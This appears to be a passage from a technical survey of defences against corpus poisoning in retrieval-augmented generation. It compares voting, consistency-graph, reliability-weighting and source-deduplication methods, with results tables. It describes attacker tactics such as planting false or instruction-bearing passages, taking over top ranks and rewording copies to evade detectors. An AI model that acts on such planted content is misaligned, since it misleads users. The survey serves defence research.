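| 2 | 1947 | 1947 |
| 1 | 1947 | 1931 |
| 0 | 1931 | 1931 |

Removing one page at a time gives the same result in both cases and makes every page look unimportant. The difference appears only when the experimenter removes two pages. Five false pages have 32 possible combinations, including none and all, which is few enough to test every one.

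## Defences that trust the majority of documents

Several defences use agreement among documents to protect against false ones. They assume that the documents giving the true answer outnumber the false ones, and they limit any one document's influence. An ordinary RAG system sets no such limit, so one persuasive false passage can outweigh several genuine ones.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, most clearly state the assumption that genuine documents containing useful information outnumber the planted ones. Without this majority, they argue, even a person relying only on the documents could not answer accurately.

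### One vote per document

RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each retrieved document separately, then combines the answers. A false document can corrupt the answer drawn from it, but it can't change how the model reads the other documents. For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG combines the answers by counting votes.

Counting makes a guarantee possible. Suppose the system retrieves k documents and the attacker controls k′ of them. The planted documents push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so k − k′ genuine documents still vote. If the leading answer among them has v₁ votes and the runner-up has v₂, the attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up. The leader is therefore safe whenever

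v₁ − v₂ > k′

This holds whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Xiang and colleagues call a question certified when the safe answer is also correct. With one planted document among ten, they certified 71% of multiple-choice news questions from RealtimeQA for Mistral-7B and 69% for Llama 2 7B.

Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded in many ways. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword at most once per answer, and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords without seeing any documents. Another version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs assign to each possible next token. Each document's influence is limited because no probability can exceed one.

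For these two versions, the certified share was 31% to 38% on RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. The other questions might still be answered correctly under a weaker attack, since certification covers the worst possible one. Against the attack by Zou and colleagues, RobustRAG cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B from 80% to 15% or less on RealtimeQA and from 37% to 12% or less on Natural Questions. When the attacker controlled five of the ten documents, the certified share fell to zero.

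### When most documents are silent

If one of ten retrieved documents is planted, the other nine may contribute fewer than nine votes against it, because many retrieved documents don't answer the question. RobustRAG prompts the model to reply "I don't know" for such documents and leaves those replies out of the count.

Suppose the system retrieves ten pages about the Veldmoor Bridge and only one of them gives the opening date, 1931. The other nine describe the river, the town or the bridge's repairs. An attacker then plants two pages that give the date as 1947, and these replace two of those nine in the results. A majority vote now favours 1947 by two to one, although only a fifth of the retrieved pages are false.

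| Pages giving 1931 | Pages giving 1947 | Silent pages | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 1947 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1931 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1931 |

The false pages have the same share of the context in the last three rows, so that share is a poor guide to whether a vote is safe. The guarantee requires the winning answer to lead by more than k′ votes, so an answer can win the vote without being certified. A single true page gives 1931 a lead of one vote, which is not enough even when k′ is 1. Certifying an answer against k′ planted documents takes at least k′ + 1 genuine documents that state it.

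The keyword version doesn't simply pick the winner. For short answers, it keeps every keyword whose count reaches

min(0.2 × number of answers, 3)

When three pages yield answers, the threshold is 0.6, so both dates are kept. The model must then choose between them from a list that shows neither the counts nor the documents, and it may rely on its prior. If all ten pages yielded answers, the threshold would be 2, and a date from two planted pages would still reach the final step. A higher threshold removes more false keywords, but Xiang and colleagues found that it also removes more true ones.

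A lone true document is a realistic case. In the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), most Natural Questions queries retrieved only one correct text among five. Web search returns a somewhat higher share of correct documents. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, searched Google for questions from three datasets and checked which results contained the correct answer word for word. On average, 31% of results did for Natural Questions, 26% for RealtimeQA and 19% for TriviaQA. At those rates, two or three planted documents in ten could often match the number of correct ones. The true figures may be higher, because an exact match misses answers worded differently.

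### Keeping the largest consistent set

ReliabilityRAG also starts by having the model answer from each document separately, but it uses the answers only to choose which documents to keep. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system draws a graph with one point per document and joins two points if the second model estimates at least a 0.5 probability that their answers contradict each other. It then finds the largest set of documents in which no two are joined and gives the first model all of them together. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the higher-ranked documents.

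If the second model never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the documents are false, this procedure keeps exactly the genuine ones. The genuine documents all agree, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of the documents. Any consistent set that contains a false document must exclude every genuine one, so it contains fewer than half.

Shen and colleagues also prove that even if the second model makes mistakes, the chance that a false document enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. The proof assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are false, that the model's error rates are low enough, and that its errors on different pairs are independent. With eight genuine documents and mid-range values for the theorem's constants, the theorem requires that the model see a contradiction between two genuine answers at most 3% of the time,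 and miss one between a genuine and a false answer at most 15% of the time.

The theorem applies only to large numbers of documents, so Shen and colleagues simulated smaller numbers. They tested ten documents with a 5% rate of imagined contradictions and a 20% or 40% rate of missed ones. False documents rarely entered the set until more than about three of the ten were false.

These numbers count only documents that address the question, because the system drops the others before it draws the graph. In the bridge example, three pages remain. The page giving 1931 contradicts both pages giving 1947, so the two false pages form the largest consistent set. The system rejects the true page even if it ranks first, since rank only decides between sets of equal size. With a single false page, the sets would be equal in size, and the system would choose the higher-ranked page.

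Shen and colleagues tested the method by planting one false document among ten, in either the first or last position. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 RealtimeQA questions.

| Model | Defence | No attack | False document first | False document last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 64% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | RobustRAG, keywords | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |
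| GPT-4o-mini | None | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG probably does better than RobustRAG because, in the final step, the model reads whole documents instead of keywords. The difference was larger when the task was to write a short biography. On this task, without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG, 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence.

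The results with several malicious documents are harder to apply to real searches, because Shen and colleagues first replaced every document that lacked the answer with a rewording of one that had it. The attacker then controlled up to four of the ten documents and planted instructions in them instead of false facts. With four malicious documents, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%.

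Filling the context with relevant documents is a fair way to isolate the effect of the attack. But it gave the true documents a majority that the search had not found, and much of that majority was reworded copies. In the original search results, the same four false documents would often have outnumbered the true ones.

### A majority of combinations

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looks for a majority among groups of retrieved texts instead of among answers. By default, the system retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group by its texts' embeddings and looks for the group at the centre of the tightest cluster that covers more than half of all groups. The model then receives a weighted average of that group's three embeddings instead of the texts.

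For the guarantee to hold, groups without any planted text must be in the majority:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

Here K is the number of retrieved texts, ε the number of planted ones, n the group size, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b items from a. With eight retrieved texts and groups of three, there are 56 possible groups. If one text is planted, 35 groups, a majority, contain no planted text. If two are planted, only 20 do. The default settings therefore protect against only one planted text. In the bridge example, where two of the ten pages are planted, 56 of the 120 groups contain no planted page, which is just under half.

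Even when the condition holds, the guarantee only limits how far an attack can move the final embedding, measured as an angle. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, under the attack by Zou and colleagues, the average limit was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. Nobody has shown that keeping the embedding within such a limit keeps the answer correct.

The method also requires clean groups to lie apart from groups that contain a planted text. Tan and colleagues write in their main text that they don't assume strict separation, but in their appendix they call a separation condition necessary for choosing a clean group.

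The results are still strong. With one planted text among eight, PRA-RAG cut the attack success rate for Mistral-7B from 46% to 1% on Natural Questions and from 48% to 3% on HotpotQA. For GPT-5-mini, the rate was at most 9% across four attacks and three datasets.

The attack also failed in a test where most groups contained a planted text, so the guarantee did not apply. Tan and colleagues retrieved 20 texts, four of them planted, and used groups of five. Only 28% of the possible groups contained no planted text, yet the attack succeeded on at most 2% of questions. This was probably because the planted texts had embeddings that were easy to tell apart from the rest, which may not be true of a different attack.

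Blocking the false answer did not always lead the model to give the correct one. On HotpotQA, Mistral-7B answered 37% of questions correctly under attack with PRA-RAG and 56% with RobustRAG, compared with 55% with no attack and no defence. Choosing three texts out of eight can easily omit one of the documents needed to answer a HotpotQA question.

Documents that don't contain the answer cause a similar problem. If one of ten pages is planted, one gives the true date and the other eight don't give a date, 84 groups of three exclude the planted page, but only 28 of those include the page with the true date. A majority of pages without a date can help to exclude a false page without supplying the answer.

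### How defences fared as false passages multiplied

The guarantees so far cover only small numbers of false documents, while attackers usually plant five. Dahal and Xiong tested several defences on sets of five retrieved passages in which either one or all five were false. They adapted the defences to run on the same saved contexts with Llama-3-8B, so the results may differ from those of the original systems.

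One of them was TrustRAG, which first groups the retrieved documents by the similarity of their embeddings and removes suspicious clusters. The model then compares the remaining documents with its own knowledge and tries to resolve any conflict. Another defence was a sentence in the prompt that told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The table shows how many outputs contained the false answer and how many clearly endorsed it, for 100 HotpotQA questions.

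| Defence | Appeared, one planted | Appeared, five planted | Endorsed, one planted | Endorsed, five planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 96 | 35 | 77 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 60 | 91 | 34 | 58 |
| Caution in the prompt | 72 | 94 | 61 | 76 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 32 | 11 | 9 |

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that make the system refuse to answer when the retrieved passages show an unusual pattern. The two best used only the retrieval scores. One measured the gap between scores and the other measured their spread, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary questions. With one planted passage, each detector caught 59 of the 60 outputs that contained the false answer. With five planted passages, 96 outputs contained the false answer and neither detector caught any of them.

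As the number of false passages grew, the detectors became worse at preventing the false answer and TrustRAG became better, probably because they look for different things. A single planted passage matched the question far better than the four genuine ones, so its score stood out. Five planted passages filled every slot with similar scores, so none stood out. Looser thresholds didn't help. Even when the detectors were allowed to flag 20% of ordinary questions, none of the six that Dahal and Xiong tried caught more than 4 of the 96.

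TrustRAG's first stage, by contrast, looks for passages that resemble each other, so it has nothing to compare a lone passage with. This explanation is plausible but untested, because Dahal and Xiong did not run the two stages separately. Shen and colleagues object that TrustRAG relies on false documents forming a separate cluster, which an attacker has good reason to avoid.

TrustRAG appeared to fail with one planted passage mostly because of how the outputs were scored. It removed the false answer from 20 outputs and seemed to introduce it into 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. The other 14 outputs mentioned the false answer but questioned or rejected it. When only outputs that endorse the false answer are counted, TrustRAG helped with one planted passage, as it did with five.

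The keyword method could hardly have worked with five planted passages, since the context then contained no genuine ones. It failed with one planted passage because a HotpotQA question usually needs two genuine passages, so the model may be unable to answer from either alone, while the planted passage contains a complete answer. On Natural Questions, where one passage is often enough, the method cut endorsements from 42 to 20. Xiang and colleagues designed RobustRAG for questions that a single passage can answer and suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

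The caution in the prompt made matters worse. When one passage was false, it raised endorsements from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong do not explain why. Without any planted passage, the caution reduced the number of HotpotQA outputs containing the attacker's answer from 17 to 4, which suggests that it may have made the model commit to whichever answer the documents stated most directly, without helping it judge which document was unreliable. Testing a neutral instruction of the same length would show whether the warning itself had this effect.

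It is unclear how much TrustRAG harms answers when there is no attack. Dahal and Xiong ran 200 HotpotQA questions without an attack, and the judge rated 87 of the undefended answers correct. With TrustRAG, it rated 20 of those 87 correct and 5 wrong, and left the other 62 undecided. TrustRAG may therefore have made between 5 and 67 correct answers wrong. Its answers had a median length of about 170 words, which makes them hard to compare with a short reference answer. The judge was also less reliable on correctness than on endorsement. On correctness, it agreed with human reviewers in 50 of 68 decided cases.

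### Rank and reputation as tie-breakers

If every document's vote counts equally, two false documents that agree will outvote a single true one. Some designers of these defences respond that a system may have more information about a document than the answer it gives, such as how highly a search engine ranked it and how often its source has been right before.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, weight each source by its track record. Their system retrieves documents from each source separately, has the model answer once per source, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It then adds up the weights of the sources that gave each answer and chooses the answer with the largest total.

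The weights come from a set of test questions and need no human fact-checker. At first, every source has the same weight, and a vote settles each question. The system then calculates wᵢ, the share of source i's answers that matched the winning ones, and gives the source a new weight:

vᵢ = N × wᵢ − 1

N is the number of sources. The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they settle.

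Suppose there are nine sources. The town archive, which gives 1931, has matched the winning answer 90% of the time, while the two sites that give 1947 have each matched it 10% of the time. The archive's weight is 7.1 and each site's is −0.1, so 1931 wins even though more sources give 1947.

Hwang and colleagues tested the method on simulated sources, using 200 questions per dataset to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy. In one version, each source was right either 90% or 10% of the time. They report that the method consistently outperformed alternatives that ignored reliability, such as equal-weight voting and RobustRAG.

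Weighting still requires an honest majority. The first vote counts all sources equally, so a group that usually makes the same false claims could win it and gain weight. Weighting also offers little protection against an attack on a single question, because someone who changes a date on a generally accurate site benefits from that site's weight. The simulated sources made errors at random, so the experiment didn't test this.

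Shen and colleagues' defence relies on how the search ranks documents. For larger searches, it draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, and a document's chance of selection falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. The model answers from each pair, and the system then looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. In a test with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, a malicious document ended up in the final selection for 61.4% of questions when it was ranked first and 0.8% when it was ranked last.

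With these weights, the method's reliability depends heavily on how high the planted documents rank. If they hold 10% of the total weight, 81% of pairs are clean on average, and a clean majority is very likely. Five planted documents in the top five places would hold 41% of the weight, and only 35% of pairs would be clean on average.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether attackers can reach the top ranks. Shen and colleagues argue that search companies have spent more than two decades learning to resist manipulation. Xiang and colleagues avoid using rank because attackers can influence it. Each position is reasonable for a different kind of system. Public search engines take a site's reputation into account, but the retrievers in most attack experiments score only how well a text matches the question, and five planted passages took nearly all of the top five places in those experiments.

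Shen and colleagues reordered Google's results with a program that scores relevance and chose the malicious documents' ranks themselves, so their experiments don't resolve the question.

They also suggest choosing the consistent set with the greatest total weight, rather than the one with the most documents, but did not test this. Suppose the true page about the bridge ranks first with a weight of 1, and weights again fall by 10% per rank. Two false pages ranked ninth and tenth would have a combined weight of 0.82, so the true page would be chosen. The false pages would be chosen if they ranked second and third, where their combined weight would be 1.71.

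## Defences that count sources instead of documents

Defences that count sources estimate which documents share an origin, then count each origin once or give its documents less weight. If a system recognised that one person wrote both planted pages about the Veldmoor Bridge, it could give them a single vote, and they would tie with the one true page instead of outvoting it. These defences do not require most of the documents to be true, but they do require the true origins to outnumber the false ones that the system counts as separate.

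### Grouping copies by their wording

The detector that Metales and colleagues used to link 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to near-copies splits the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping runs of five words. It then estimates how many runs two articles share:

overlap = (runs in both articles) / (runs in either article)

Two articles from different outlets count as linked if their overlap is at least about 0.6, and linked articles form a group. The sample contained 12,243 groups. Most spanned two outlets, and 165 spanned more than ten.

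The researchers labelled 150 linked pairs with the help of an AI assistant. In 123 (82%), one article depended on the other or on a shared source. The other 27 shared only standard text, such as login pages. Deleting lines that appeared in at least 20 articles raised the share of dependent pairs to 97%.

Metales and colleagues made their own copies of 200 articles to find out how many copies the detector misses. The detector linked 92% of the copies they had edited the way newspapers edit agency stories, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded.

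### One report per group

The researchers then simulated 30 days of news for a small model that learns from the claims it reads. A second model, the judge, decided which claims the first should learn. The news contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones, and each false claim appeared in one original report and ten copies. The judge read either every report of a claim or only the earliest from each detected group, up to ten reports in both cases. The simulation linked each copy to its original with a probability of 92%, the rate measured for edited reprints.

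| Judge | Copied false claims accepted, all reports | Copied false claims accepted, one report per group | Change in true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56% | 35% | −4.2 points |
| phi4 14B | 57% | 33% | −1.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | −0.5 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | −1.2 points |

Removing copies lowered the acceptance of false claims by 0.10 to 0.24, while the acceptance of true claims fell by a mean of at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited least, probably because a single report already persuaded it most of the time, and removing the other four copies leaves that one in place.

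A system could also do without the judge and accept any claim that appears in two separate groups. In the simulation this rule admitted 57% of the copied false claims. The detector has to catch all ten copies, because a single missed copy looks like a second source. If each miss is independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

The same calculation gives 34% for five copies and 81% for twenty, so the rule becomes less safe as copies are added, which is the weakness it was supposed to remove. It also rejected half of the true claims, because each of those had only one source.

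### Comparing names instead of words

A reworded article usually keeps the names and numbers of the original, while a reporter who gathers information separately tends to add new ones. Metales and colleagues used this difference to look for rewrites:

novelty = (names, numbers and quotations found only in the later report) / (all those in the later report)

A report counted as a copy if its novelty, the share of its items that were new, was below 0.4. Suppose a second article on the opening of the Veldmoor Bridge contains ten items. If two are new, its novelty is 0.2 and it counts as a copy. If six are new, its novelty is 0.6 and it counts as a separate report.

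The test caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model had written them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. But it recognised just 11 of 63 natural derivatives (17%), which are articles that journalists had based on the same agency story, press release or interview. Journalists often add new names and figures when they rework such material. With the threshold raised to 0.5, the test caught 30% of the derivatives and flagged five of the independent pairs.

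A standard comparison of word frequencies separated rewrites from independent reports about as well as comparing names did. The original five-word comparison was better than names at ranking natural derivatives above independent reports, because some derivatives keep long passages of their source.

Metales and colleagues next inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detectors on the articles. The table shows the share of false claims that two judges accepted.

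| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Machine rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites designed to defeat the test | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Coordinated sources that did not copy each other | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The first row overstates the benefit because the researchers had found these reprints with the same wording detector. The rewrites don't have this problem. Their results were better than independent misses would predict, partly because misses cluster. In 20 groups of ten ordinary rewrites, the detector missed 6% of the copies. If misses were independent, 46% of groups would have at least one undetected copy, but only 15% did. Twenty groups written by one model are too few to show that misses would cluster in the same way for other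 attackers' rewrites.

The last row matters most for planted documents. Someone who writes five separate pages for one question may not have copied anything, so the pages may have no more in common than five honest pages on the same subject. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text at agency credits, outlet ownership, publication times and shared errors. For the operator of a private collection, the account that added each document may be an even better clue.

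### How much a group should count

Once a system has grouped its documents, it must decide how much weight to give each group. Shao and colleagues compared two rules on their test cases. The first keeps only each source's earliest report, while the second takes the majority of the source's three reports and counts it as a single report. The table shows each rule's expected squared distance from the exact probability.

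| Dependence between a source's reports | Keep the earliest report | Keep the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The majority rule does better because the earliest report is sometimes the one that disagrees with the other two. Both rules still give too little weight to a source whose reports all agree, unless the reports are perfect copies.

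Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes a discount instead. The system multiplies the log-odds from each report in a group of m by

discount = 1 / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

and adds up the results for all groups. This is the effective-number formula expressed per report, where ρ is the correlation between reports in the group.

Suppose a system retrieves eight pages about the bridge. Three independent pages give 1931, and five pages by one author give 1947. The two dates start out equally likely. Each report is right 65% of the time, so an undiscounted report adds 0.619 to the log-odds of the date it gives. With ρ at 0.6, each of the author's five pages keeps 1/3.4 of its weight, so together they count as 1.47 reports. The probability of 1931 then depends on how well the system grouped the pages.

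| Grouping | Reports for 1931 | Reports for 1947 | Probability of 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5 | 0.22 |
| All five false pages together | 3 | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| Four false pages together, one missed | 3 | 2.43 | 0.59 |
| Three false pages together, two missed | 3 | 3.36 | 0.44 |
| All five false pages together, and the three true pages wrongly grouped | 1.36 | 1.47 | 0.48 |

Mistakes in grouping do more harm here than a poor choice of ρ. If all five false pages are in one group and the true pages are separate, 1931 stays ahead for any ρ above 1/6. But leaving two of the five false pages out of the group puts 1947 ahead, as does treating the three true pages as copies of one another.

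A discount also can't restore pages that the retriever left out. If the five false pages fill the context, the discount lowers the probability of 1947 from 0.96 to 0.71, but 1947 is still the best-supported date. The system could at least respond to the lower probability by searching again or declining to answer.

Wu did not estimate ρ from data or test any rule for forming the groups. Wu describes the discount as exact only at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1. Wu evaluated a system that used a weighted vote with hand-set weights, so the results are not evidence that the discount works.

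### What the reports cannot reveal

In a Sybil attack, one participant in a network poses as many. Bara applies the idea to evidence and calls a new report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information about the truth for someone who already has the earlier reports:

I(truth; new report | earlier reports) = 0

I is mutual information, which measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An exact copy meets the definition, as does a rewording that adds nothing. A second analyst's reading of the same accounts may not, because that analyst can notice something the first missed.

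Bara's theorem that reports alone can't always reveal copying also shows how large the resulting error must be. Suppose two reports agree, each is right 70% of the time, and the claim is as likely to be true as false beforehand. If the second report is a copy, the probability that the claim is true remains 0.70. If the reports are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845

The method must give the same answer in both cases, so the best it can do is answer halfway between the two figures, which is wrong by 0.072 in each case. Information about how reliable the reports are does not help, because the proof already assumes the method has it.

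Despite the theorem, similar wording can still be useful evidence of copying. A system that knew how often similar pages are copies could be right on average but would still misjudge some pages. An attacker can cause more of these errors by planting the kind of pages the system misjudges.

Bara also proves that reports based only on one piece of evidence can't together contain more information than that evidence. This limits how much repetition should influence a system once it knows the reports' origins. The discount formula turns the limit into exact weights only for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed and equally correlated, with equal variance, not for pages that state a date or a name.

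In Bara's experiments, the share of ranges containing the true value fell to 26% when the formula ignored the reports' common document, but stayed between 85% and 94% when the formula allowed for it. The remaining shortfall arose largely because the model tended to repeat its own mistakes when it reread the same document. Allowing for those repeated mistakes raised the share to between 94% and 95%. Bara added this correction after seeing the first formula fall short, but estimated its settings from separate data.

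Grouping reports by the similarity of their written explanations worked badly in the same setting. Bara drew four reports from either one document or four, and independently varied whether the explanations were worded alike. Changing the wording altered the average number of detected groups by 1.43, while changing the number of documents altered it by only 0.04. The test was deliberately artificial, with explanations taken from templates unrelated to the documents' content. It also used one small model and invented company memos, so it is weak evidence of how often such grouping fails on real web pages.

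Records of where documents came from are better evidence of independence than the documents' wording, but two pages with different recorded origins may rely on a common source that nobody recorded. Someone who wants planted pages to look independent also has a reason to falsify the records.

### Which methods have faced a retriever

Metales and colleagues gave their judges claim sentences from a stream of news, and Bara gave a model invented memos. Neither experiment required a retriever to find the documents in a large collection. But Bara cites a 2026 benchmark by Lee and Kim in which false passages with varied wording got past the near-duplicate filters in a RAG system. That result is consistent with the detector's failure on machine rewrites.

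*Beyond Memory Majority* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most developed test with retrieval. In the systems it studied, several language model agents store notes in a shared memory and later retrieve ten of them to answer a question. Notes by different agents can come from the same observation, so the retrieved notes can form a false majority.

Their method uses a trained network to divide each note among up to six evidence groups. The division depends on the question, because two notes from one source may repeat each other on one point and differ on another. The method averages the support for an answer within each group, so a group doesn't count for more just because it has more members. It then adds up the group averages, weighted by reliability. If the notes seem to come from too few independent sources, the method searches again with a different query or follows a recorded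 link back to a note's source. It can take up to three such steps.

Lin and colleagues measured how often each method found the correct answer when dependent notes outnumbered the notes supporting it. The results below are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of their three benchmarks.

| Method | Correct answer recovered |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 33.5% |
| Ordinary RAG | 38.7% |
| Full method without grouping | 48.2% |
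| Full method without recorded origins | 63.4% |
| Full method | 71.2% |

Removing the grouping step hurt performance more than removing any other part. The method also worked fairly well without recorded origins, which web pages seldom have. However, the researchers made the dependent notes by paraphrasing and summarising existing ones, and they trained the network on similar examples, so separate pages written by one attacker could be much harder to group. The method also averaged 4.2 model calls per question, compared with one for ordinary RAG.

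Other work applies source counting to search results. Shao and colleagues describe *Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026), which discounts evidence when separate retrieval paths return overlapping documents and measures the effect on answer accuracy. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a check on the sources a search agent cites. A language model traces each source's support for the main claim to its origin, and the answer passes only if there are at least two separate origins. Reprints and paraphrases share an origin, while two reporters who covered an event in person count separately. The model has to judge this from the sources it is given, so Bara's theorem applies whenever they don't show where their information came from.

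### Training a model to ignore repetition

Instructions seldom undid the effect of a repeated table, so Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer as it would have without the repetition.

They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student. Each training example had two versions, one with two conflicting tables and one in which either table appeared twice. Training minimised

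loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first part keeps the probabilities the student ordinarily gives close to the teacher's. The second penalises the student when a repeated table changes the student's answer. If the teacher gives the government's figure a probability of 70% when each table appears once, the student should still give it about 70% when the rival table appears twice.

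The training examples involved newspapers and private individuals, while the tests used government offices and social media users. The researchers also told the trained model to consider how credible sources are, so the results reflect both the training and the instruction. They averaged the results over seven training runs.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government without repetition, before | Preference for government without repetition, after |
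|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no named source | 45.9 points | 9.55 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the first comparison, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its preference for the government source. The improvement also held for kinds of source absent from training, so the model had learned more than a rule about newspapers.

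The method doesn't teach the model to recognise independent reports, because the training examples contained only repeated tables. After training, the same table posted separately by two users had an effect closer to that of a single table attributed to both. That is appropriate if one user copied the other, but not if both checked the facts independently. Schuster and colleagues tested the method only on this one small model, with a forced choice between two answers, and do not know whether it would work in more realistic settings. They point out that deleting duplicates would also have solved the problem in their experiment, but that duplicates are harder to identify in a real RAG system, which should consider their source before deleting them.

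### True claims lose support as well

True claims also spread through copies, so a defence that removes the benefit of repetition removes it for true claims too. In the test on real articles, showing one report per group lowered the share of true claims accepted by 2.4 points for phi4 and by about 10 points, from 34% to 24%, for Llama 3.2. Repetition had made Llama 3.2 more likely to accept true claims as well as false ones. The filter was still worthwhile when the false claims spread by copying, since the false share of the claims Llama 3.2 accepted fell from 36% to 9%. When the false claims came from coordinated sources, that share rose from 23% to 30%, because the filter removed copies of true claims and left the false ones untouched.

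The experimental design probably keeps this drawback small. Every copied false claim had at least ten copies, whereas most groups of true reports contained a single article. If one false page contradicted a widely reprinted true story, removing copies would weaken only the support for the true story.

Rules that require several sources have greater drawbacks. Metales and colleagues tested a rule that accepts only claims found in two groups, varying the share of true claims that came from a single source. The rule had the following effect.

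| True claims with a single source | True claims accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% |

With phi4 as the judge and one report per group, the loss was only 1.0 points when 20% of true claims had a single source and 2.6 points when 80% did. A single report could still persuade the judge, so true claims did not need a second source, but false claims with only one report can be accepted for the same reason.

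Answers may also get worse, depending on which documents the system discards. Ross and colleagues found that extra copies of a page hardly affected accuracy when no document disagreed, so deleting them does little harm. But adding a document from a different genre raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 72.6% to 80.8%. A system that mistook that document for a copy would lose the gain.

The choice of which document to keep from each group also matters. Across the four models that Ross and colleagues tested, accuracy averaged 80% with a single encyclopedia-style page and 53% with a single social media post. Metales and colleagues kept the earliest report in each group, which is a reasonable guess at the origin but may not be the easiest report for a model to use. A system could avoid this loss of accuracy by giving the model the clearest report and still counting the whole group as one source.
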